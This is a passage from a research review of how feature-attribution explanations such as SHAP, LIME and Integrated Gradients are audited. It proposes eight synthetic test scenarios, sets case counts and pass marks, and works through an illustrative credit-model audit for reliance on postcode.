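### A complete checklist can still test the wrong thing

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The first seven items cover the question and the method, including the output, the features, the reference input and the random seeds. For the last three, which concern evidence, researchers should report at least one of Adebayo and colleagues' two scrambling tests, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that could apply.

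One of their examples shows why reporting a measure is not enough. It describes SHAP attributions for a credit model with an infidelity of 0.012. To calculate infidelity, a tester makes random changes I to the input and averages

(Σ Iᵢ · φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The first term is the change that the attribution predicts, and the part in square brackets is the actual change. The output is a probability, so a typical error is √0.012 ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. That is poor if the random changes usually move the probability by less than 11 points, because a method that scored every feature zero would then do better. The example does not report how much the random changes usually move the probability.

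With random noise, infidelity also measures the wrong quantity for SHAP. In the loan formula, raising income by 1 raises the score by 1, but the refused applicant's contribution score for income is −10, so infidelity's first term predicts that the score will fall by 10. The gradient gets a perfect infidelity of 0, while correct SHAP values fail. A researcher could therefore fill in all ten items without finding out whether the attributions are correct.

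The survey also describes a better test for text models, which uses a planted shortcut like the articles in the beer reviews. Sarpong and Commey call this test important because it supplies a known answer, but the checklist does not list it as evidence of faithfulness.

### Stable heatmaps that do no better than chance

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, propose six separate measurements instead of an overall score:

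- how well the attributions match the model
- whether they stay the same in repeated runs
- whether they survive an attack on the input
- whether different methods agree
- whether a model trained on only the top features still predicts well
- how long the method takes

They call this profile "noncompensatory", meaning that a strong result on one measurement cannot offset a weak result on another.

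In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained networks to recognise patterns of defects on semiconductor wafers. They then deleted pixels in the order of each attribution method's scores and, as a control, in random order. Lower values on this deletion test are better.

| Network and method | Method's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
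| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |

Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across all its layers. The other two networks are convolutional. They had a balanced accuracy of about 90%, but their Grad-CAM maps were no better than random at finding the pixels that mattered.

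The DenseNet121 maps were nevertheless very stable. When Jia and colleagues rotated or shifted the wafers slightly, or added slight noise, the maps had an average similarity of 0.89 out of 1. The highlighted area was in much the same place on most wafers, whatever the defect. An auditor who averaged stability and faithfulness could have given these maps a respectable score.

Jia and colleagues recommend an audit workflow with three controls: random pixel order, RISE as a second method, and a second way of replacing pixels. Their own ranking changed when they replaced pixels with blurred ones instead of zeros. Attention Rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on ResNet18 became the best, with a score of 0.559.

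RISE is not a dependable standard either. On the wafers, it scored between 0.09 and 0.13, better than every other method, but the test favors RISE because both blank out parts of the image with zeros. On photographs of manufactured products, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. Under the workflow, auditors should diagnose the problem if an explanation does not survive the controls, but the workflow doesn't define what counts as surviving.

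### Inputs that could not exist

Domain rules can show that a test uses impossible inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues studied models that classify computer network traffic as normal or malicious. LIME's altered copies of a connection can break the rules of network traffic. For example, a copy may have a maximum packet length below its average. The model never has to handle such a connection, so its output is weak evidence of how it treats real traffic.

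If a method queries only inputs that obey the declared rules, it provably gives the same attributions for any two models that give the same answers on those inputs. If it also queries inputs that break the rules, the attributions can differ.

The researchers then compared standard attribution methods with versions designed to respect the rules, using four datasets and three kinds of classifier. Standard LIME gave the same top features in every run in 6 of the 12 cases. In those six, the top features of the rule-respecting version had an average overlap of only 0.575, where 1 means identical.

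El-Mahmoud and colleagues interpret this as variability that standard LIME had hidden. The new version may instead have introduced the variability, because it also draws the altered copies differently. Repeating the test with more copies would show whether the difference is only sampling noise.

The faithfulness results don't favour the new version either. Faithfulness was measured as the correlation between the attributions and the effect of replacing top features with their averages. This correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 cases, and on neural networks LIME's average fell from 0.28 to −0.07. But replacing features with their averages can also create impossible traffic. If a column is 1 for connections that use a certain protocol and 0 for others, its average is a fraction, which no real connection can have. The experiment shows that the choice of inputs can reverse a conclusion, but it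 cannot establish which version of LIME is more faithful.

### Should disagreement stop an audit?

*Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) proposes guidelines for models that make predictions from DNA. The authors used a language model to help survey 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics. They found that 86% used only one interpretability method and that nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate it. A manual check of 100 papers agreed with 98% of the language model's answers.

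Under their guidelines, researchers should use at least three methods of different types and compare them with random scores and shuffled sequences. They should fix the criteria before looking at the explanations and report results for all test cases. They should also test different conditions, such as DNA rich in the letters G and C and DNA rich in A and T. If the methods strongly disagree or do about as well as random scores, the researchers should stop.

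Zhou and colleagues ran five attribution methods on three models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. They used five proteins and more than 88,000 sequences with known binding sites. The average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods.

On one of the models, the highlighted region overlapped the binding site of the protein CTCF by a median of more than 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was usually close to zero. The researchers had chosen a fourth protein, MAX, as an easy case that any valid method must pass, but the median overlap for MAX was only between 0.2 and 0.4.

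These results show that the methods often fail to find the binding site, but not that they misdescribe the models, because a model can predict binding without using the binding site. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, so a model might respond to how common those letters are. An attribution spread over the whole sequence would then be correct. The deletion test fits this explanation, since masking the highest-scoring positions hardly changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP.

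Stopping whenever methods disagree is also too simple a rule. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree because they measure different things. Methods can also agree because they share an assumption. In the network traffic study, the rule-respecting versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation above 0.91 on three of the four datasets, but both were applied to the same network and used the same rule for choosing the reference input.

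When attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that the methods explain the same output and features, then comparing their references and measuring their sampling error. A researcher should treat the disagreement as real only if it remains once these match. An auditor could use this procedure before deciding to stop.

### Who tests the guidelines?

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) discusses tools that explain a network by its internal mechanisms, rather than feature attribution methods. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their experiments were not comparable.

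Lan and colleagues want researchers to propose, debate and revise guidelines on a shared platform, with experiments as evidence. Their examples include running a tool on a random model, reporting cases where it fails, and changing the model's internals to check a claimed cause. They state that they do not aim to give specific guidelines themselves.

They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. The other four proposals have not had that testing and refinement, and none reports an experiment in which auditors who followed its rules reached more accurate conclusions than those who did not.

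### The missing test cases

The table compares what each document asks of the explanation method itself.

| Document | What it asks for | Test cases or numbers it names |
|---|---|---|
| Sarpong and Commey | A scrambling test, a faithfulness measure and a stability measure | At least one of each |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Adequate results on every relevant measurement | Inputs that obey domain rules |
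| Jia and colleagues | Comparison with random order, RISE and another pixel replacement | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Several methods, random and shuffled controls | At least three methods; different kinds of DNA |
| Lan and colleagues | Controls, reports of failures and causal checks, as examples | None |
| Regulation B and its commentary | Reasons that match the factors the lender used | None |
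| 2022 credit circular | Validation of the explanation's accuracy | None |
| SR 11-7 | Nothing specific to explanations | None |
| EU AI Act | Clear and meaningful explanations | None |
| Medical device principles | Understandable logic, when available | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, scope statement | No required test | None |

Four of the five research proposals call for some kind of random control, and all five call for more than one kind of evidence. But none requires a case in which the correct attribution is known from the way the model was built, sets a pass mark, or specifies how many cases an auditor needs.

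Occlusion's scores change when the model's weights change, are the same in every run, and beat a random order on many models. A developer could report all of this and complete Sarpong and Commey's checklist, even though occlusion gives zero to both causes of the insurer's flag in the earlier OR example. Redundant features like these are not among the eight failure modes in the survey's summary, so the developer would not have to mention the problem, which a single OR test would reveal.

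## What should the minimum set of scenarios be, and how many cases does each need?

A scenario belongs in a required set if it catches a failure that researchers have observed and that the other scenarios would miss. The eight scenarios below meet this condition, though the evidence for one of them is thin. This set is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use it reach better conclusions.

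### Eight scenarios

| Scenario | What it exposes | Model | Measure | Control to beat | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary functions | Wrong credit in simple logic, software errors | Built by hand | Largest error in any feature's score | Equal scores for all features | Never, but a tester may leave out functions that the audited model cannot contain |
| Irrelevant features | Tiny scores that add up | Built by hand, many inputs | Noise mass | Random scores | The audited model has fewer than about 20 inputs |
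| Weak signal | Small real effects that get no credit | Built by hand, with the smallest effect that matters | Share of cases in which the feature outscores every irrelevant one | Replacing the feature and rerunning the model | Only large effects matter |
| Correlated noise | Confusion of use with association | Built by hand, with a suppressor variable | Error against two answer keys, one for each meaning | Each feature's correlation with the output, or an edge detector for images | The inputs are independent, which is rare |
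| Changed settings and seeds | Conclusions that change between runs | The audited model, plus a hand-built pair of cases with different reasons | Share of run pairs that lead to different conclusions | Constant scores | Only the repeated runs, if the method uses no random numbers |
| Planted artefact, known to the auditor | Missed reliance in trained models | Trained on the audit's own kind of data | Share of models in which the artefact scores highest | An edge detector, or a guess based on position | The auditor will test the suspected artefact by editing inputs |
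| Planted artefact, unknown to the auditor | Problems that people overlook in correct scores | As above | Share of models in which auditors name the artefact | The same auditors without attributions | The audit concerns one named feature |
| Artefact present but unused | False alarms | Trained on data in which the artefact is uninformative | Share of models wrongly flagged | An edge detector, which flags every visible artefact | Never |

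### The failure behind each scenario

Occlusion shows why the elementary functions are necessary. It gives zero to both causes in an OR, but it could pass all the other scenarios if each contained only one cause.

A ranking test can miss attribution that a method spreads over irrelevant features. On Katakam's linear task, LIME was best at identifying the five useful features, but it gave 17% of its attribution to the other fifteen, compared with 7% for AGOP-IxG. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports a similar weakness for decision trees, where methods that fit a simpler model, as LIME does, overrated irrelevant variables.

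The number of irrelevant features should vary. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added between one and ten noise features for every original one. SHAP gave the original features a larger share of the attribution on inputs where the model's uncertainty from limited data was low, so a tester who samples only such inputs will underestimate how much attribution goes to noise features. Trained networks complicate the test further. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), noise features changed the order of the SHAP values, and the size of the network's layers affected which design gave the steadier ranking. A hand-built model avoids this problem because the tester knows that the irrelevant features have zero weight.

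The evidence for the weak-signal scenario is the thinnest. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, simulated 600 examples with 1,000 features, ten of which were related to the outcome, and trained a model made of decision trees. SHAP values from a single model placed only four of the ten in the top ten and gave zero to the one with the strongest signal. Xiang and colleagues then resampled the data ten times, retrained the model each time, and scored each feature by

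(share of runs with a nonzero score) × (median nonzero score)² / (standard deviation)

This placed eight of the ten useful features in the top ten. But SHAP's zero may have been correct, since the tree model may never have split on that feature. LIME's result is more suspicious, because it ranked one useful feature 999th while SHAP ranked the same feature 12th. If both explained the same model, LIME missed something the model used. Testing the methods on a hand-built model that gives a feature a small known weight would settle such cases.

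Tests with correlated noise can reveal failures in methods such as Pattern, which gives zero attribution to a feature that the model subtracts on every input. Rerunning a method with different settings and seeds can reveal instability in methods such as KernelSHAP, whose top feature often changed between runs on one credit dataset.

For the artefact scenarios, a tester can use Adebayo and colleagues' 85% and 10% cut-offs to decide whether a model relies on the artefact. They also advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the artefact and for the class it indicates, because an attribution for another class may not show that the model relies on it.

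The known-artefact scenario catches methods that handle small functions but fail on trained models, as Integrated Gradients did with the trigger word. When the artefact was unknown, people who saw SmoothGrad maps did not reject the faulty dog classifier, even though the maps resembled the correct answer. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, so a method could pass this scenario. The last scenario catches methods that highlight an artefact the model does not use. Integrated Gradients highlighted the tag on dog pictures about equally whether or not the network relied on it, so it would pass a test that included only networks that relied on the tag.

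### How many cases?

If a method fails on a share p of all cases, it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a method passes 59 cases with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 cases with no failures. Doctors approximate this bound as 3 divided by the number of cases, which they call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe after a short series of operations without complications.

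Demanding a perfect result is hard on good methods. A method that fails in only 1% of cases has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59. Allowing a few failures in a larger sample keeps the same 5% bound and rejects fewer good methods:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a method with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The difference grows when a method has to pass several scenarios. If the results are independent, a method with a 1% failure rate in each scenario passes all eight scenarios less than 1% of the time under the first rule and 74% of the time under the last.

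For each elementary function, a reasonable choice is 59 cases with no failures, because a correct method should get them all right. The noisy scenarios and repeated runs involve chance, and each case takes little compute, so 181 cases with up to four failures suits them better. For planted artefacts, 59 models is a sensible target when training takes little compute.

In the artefact scenarios, each model counts as one case, because the aim is to estimate how often the method fails on models of this kind. Pictures from the same network are not independent cases. If results within a network have a correlation of 0.5, ten pictures from each of six networks carry about as much information as 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 11 independent cases. The bound on the failure rate is then about 24%, compared with 5% for 60 independent cases.

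The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If 1% of the test functions are ORs, 59 random functions have a 55% chance of containing none, so a method that always fails on ORs could pass. The minimum set therefore needs a separate test for each type of function. The bound also does not transfer to the audited model, because that model's inputs and internal logic come from another distribution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses how prior knowledge can enter such calculations. A tester who knows of a method's weakness should test for that weakness directly, whatever the bound.

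### Combining conditions

A method may handle many irrelevant features and correlated noise separately but fail when both are present. Testing every combination quickly requires too many cases. Four factors with three levels each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or 14,661 cases at 181 cases per combination.

Software testers face the same problem. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give the example of a program that fails only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Finding this fault takes a test with both conditions, but the same test can also check pairs of other settings. Nine combinations are enough to cover every pair of levels of four factors:

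| Irrelevant features per useful one | Correlation of the noise | Signal | Reference input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Strong | Average |
| 1 | 0.4 | Medium | Zeros |
| 1 | 0.8 | Weak | Typical success |
| 3 | 0 | Medium | Typical success |
| 3 | 0.4 | Weak | Average |
| 3 | 0.8 | Strong | Zeros |
| 10 | 0 | Weak | Zeros |
| 10 | 0.4 | Strong | Typical success |
| 10 | 0.8 | Medium | Average |

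Any two columns of the table contain each of the nine possible pairs of levels exactly once. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* calls such a table a covering array and notes that finding the smallest one is hard in general, so software usually searches for a good approximation. The nine combinations need 1,629 cases in total, at 181 each.

The nine rows cover every pair of levels, but only 36 of the 108 combinations of levels from three of the four factors. They miss the combination that may be hardest, which has ten irrelevant features per useful one, a correlation of 0.8 and a weak signal. A tester should add it as a tenth row, which brings the total to 1,810 cases.

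Kuhn and colleagues report that in one NASA application a single setting triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. They also warn that pairwise testing can miss 10–40% of faults, or more, and is not sufficient for critical software. These figures come from ordinary programs, and nobody has counted how many conditions must coincide before an attribution method fails. Testing only the nine rows therefore saves money but could miss an unknown share of failures.

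Spreading one sample over all nine combinations requires even fewer cases but supports a weaker conclusion. If there are seven cases per combination and all 63 pass, the upper bound on the average failure rate is below 5%, but the bound for any single combination is 35%.

For trained models, label quality is another useful factor to vary. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) varied the share of wrong labels from 0 to 35% while keeping the number of examples and features fixed, so the effect of the labels can be separated from that of the features.

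### Where to set the pass mark

A fixed pass mark is easy to apply, but its meaning depends on the test. For example, a map that highlights everything can reach an F1 of 0.5 if enough pixels matter. Comparing a method with a control avoids this problem because both are tested on the same cases. If the method beats the control on at least 37 of 59 cases, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

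A method should have to beat the control and also reach a fixed threshold, set by the end task, at which its errors are too small to change the auditor's conclusion. The threshold is needed because a method can beat the control and still be mostly wrong. On Katakam's interaction task, six of the 20 features were useful, so a random choice of six would be 30% correct on average. LIME scored 36.7%, which is better than chance, but almost two thirds of the features it picked were wrong.

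The control must be able to exploit any accidental clue in the test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to a different kind of tool, AI judges that look for the step at which another AI system went wrong. It trains a predictor that is given only part of the record, such as the positions of the steps. If that predictor can still find the faulty step, a judge's high score doesn't show that the judge compared the steps with one another. In an attribution test that always puts a watermark in the same corner, the matching control highlights that corner without looking at the model. If the control does well, the tester should vary the watermark's position.

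Each scenario needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a failure. The table shows the share of useful features that two methods found on Katakam's tasks:

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 | 0.568 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 | 0.530 |
| Random choice | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.267 |

LIME has the better average even though it came last of the five methods on two of the three tasks. An auditor who relied on the average would choose the wrong one of these two methods for a model with interactions. Adding another linear task would increase LIME's lead without making it any better at interactions.

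### Auditing a credit model for reliance on postcode

All the results in this example are invented, except that occlusion fails on ORs by definition.

A lender uses a neural network with 12 inputs, including postcode, to score applicants out of 100, and refuses those who score below 60. An auditor wants to know how often postcode lowers a refused applicant's score by at least 4 points, either alone or together with one other input. This end task concerns what the model uses, so the auditor marks the tests against the answer key for use. Whether relying on postcode is lawful is a separate question.

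The auditor then fixes the settings before seeing any results. The output is the number of points, the reference is a typical successful applicant, and Shapley values divide shared effects equally. If postcode and another input together lower an applicant's score by 4 points, postcode gets −2. The auditor decides to flag every applicant whose postcode scores −1 or lower, so an error of less than 1 point cannot hide a true −2 or turn a true zero into a flag. A method passes a single case if it flags postcode when it should and not otherwise.

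Two scenarios need changes. The auditor drops the unknown artefact because the question names postcode. The elementary functions include no cancelling pair, since an effect that another input has cancelled does not lower anybody's score. The auditor then compares occlusion with Shapley sampling:

| Scenario | Cases | Failures allowed | Occlusion | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, ignored feature, interaction, AND | 59 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
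| OR of postcode and another input | 59 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Worst of the ten noisy combinations | 181 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Repeated runs on refused applicants | 181 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Models trained to use postcode | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models that receive postcode but do not use it | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion passes every case in five of the six rows, for an average of 83%, and its scores never change between runs. The auditor still rejects it because it fails the OR row, and the lender's network could use postcode in an OR.

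Shapley sampling passes, so the auditor runs it on 299 randomly chosen refusals, and it flags 21 of them. The auditor checks each flag by replacing the applicant's postcode with that of the typical successful applicant. For 15 applicants, the score rises by at least 4 points. For four others, which are ORs, the score hardly moves until the auditor also changes the number of years at the current address, and then it rises by more than that second change alone produces. The remaining two flags are false alarms.

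Postcode lowers the score by at least 4 points, alone or together with a recent move, for an estimated 6% of refused applicants (19 of 299, with a 95% interval of roughly 4–10%). Postcode did not necessarily cause all these refusals, because only applicants who already had at least 56 points are certain to pass after gaining 4.

If the method had flagged no refusals, the auditor could have concluded that it would flag fewer than 1% of them. The method may miss up to 5% of the real cases, so the bound on actual reliance would be slightly higher, at 1% / 0.95 ≈ 1.05%. Each of the two bounds could be wrong 5% of the time, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The conclusion would also depend on the lender's network using postcode in ways that resemble the test cases, which no number of cases can prove.

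### Will developers tune their methods to the suite?

Developers will probably tune their methods to the tests, and some of this tuning is welcome. If a developer improves a method until it handles every OR that a random generator can produce, the method is better. Tuning is harmful when it exploits something that exists only in the test, such as a fixed position or a reference value the test often uses. Testers can make this harder by drawing new weights, positions and functions for every evaluation and keeping some of the generator's settings secret.

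A bad method is more likely to pass if its developer can make repeated attempts. A method with a true failure rate of 5% passes all 59 cases about 5% of the time. If a developer submits 20 variants that are all this bad, and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Using new cases for each variant does not help, because each variant still gets another chance to pass by luck. The developer should choose one variant, put it through a final test with new cases, and report how many variants came before it. Hidden cases also cannot correct for tuning that an auditor cannot repeat, such as the search through 200 settings by Gjølbye and colleagues, which needed an answer key.

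### Is the suite too expensive?

The synthetic tests take little computing time. Seven elementary functions with 59 cases each and ten noisy combinations with 181 each require 2,223 attributions. In the network traffic study by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, the slowest version of SHAP took about 2 seconds per explanation and a version of Integrated Gradients took 0.055 seconds. At these speeds, the tests would take about 74 minutes with SHAP or 2 minutes with Integrated Gradients. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that synthetic data avoid the heavy computation many evaluation measures require on real datasets.

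Training models takes more compute. The two scenarios with used and unused artefacts need 59 models each, or 118 in total. That is practical for models of tabular data and feasible for small image networks, since Yilun Zhou and colleagues trained 100 for their main experiment. For a large language model, a tester may be able to train only ten versions per scenario. If the method passes on all ten, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26%. This is a weak result, but reporting it is better than implying that the method never fails.

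The unknown-artefact scenario is the most expensive because it needs participants who don't already know what the artefact is. An auditor with a small budget should limit the audit to named features rather than run this scenario with three colleagues and treat the result as proof.

### Are toy cases irrelevant?

A failure on a single OR matters if the audited model could contain the same logic as part of a larger calculation. Neural networks and decision trees both can, even though nobody deploys a network that computes only an OR. If the lender uses a plain scorecard, the failure doesn't matter and the tester should leave the OR out.

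The objection is also partly right about failures that depend on how a network computes a function. Integrated Gradients missed cancelling features on hand-built networks but did much better on trained ones. If a method fails such a test, the tester should check that a set of trained networks has learned the function, then repeat the test on them before rejecting the method. Occlusion's failure on ORs needs no second test because it follows from occlusion's formula and will occur in any network.

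A pass on hand-built cases is still weak evidence, so half of the scenarios use the audited model or models trained on similar data.

### Why not query the model directly?

This objection is largely right for the postcode audit. The auditor could have replaced the postcode of all 299 applicants, then each of the other 11 inputs, and then postcode together with each of those 11. This would also find the ORs, and it takes 299 × (1 + 1 + 11 + 11) = 7,176 runs of the model, including the original scores. Shapley sampling with 500 random orders takes 500 × 12 × 299 ≈ 1.8 million runs. Both need little computation for a small network, but the direct method is simpler and needs no attribution test.

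Experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* support the same conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

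Bilodeau and colleagues got the right answers in this experiment by querying the model directly. For each feature, they ran the model on 20 copies of the input with slightly different values, which takes 200 runs for ten features. Their SHAP estimates for tables were less accurate and took up to 50,000 runs per input, because they used 100 background samples and 500 feature subsets.

Direct queries lose this advantage when many features can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose output cannot change faster than their input. They ask whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and for a single feature they show that n random queries find such an effect with a probability of at least

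1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

Five queries therefore have a 92% chance of at least one success. For ten features that may have to change together, a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 queries, which fits a success rate of 0.4¹⁰ per query. At the same rate per feature, 20 features would require about 200 million. This is the worst case, and many real effects are easier to find.

An attribution method might shorten such a search, and the unknown-artefact scenario tests whether it does. The control group should be allowed to edit inputs and rerun the model as many times as the attribution method runs it. If auditors with attributions do not find the artefact in more models than the control group does, the result does not justify using the method in the audit.
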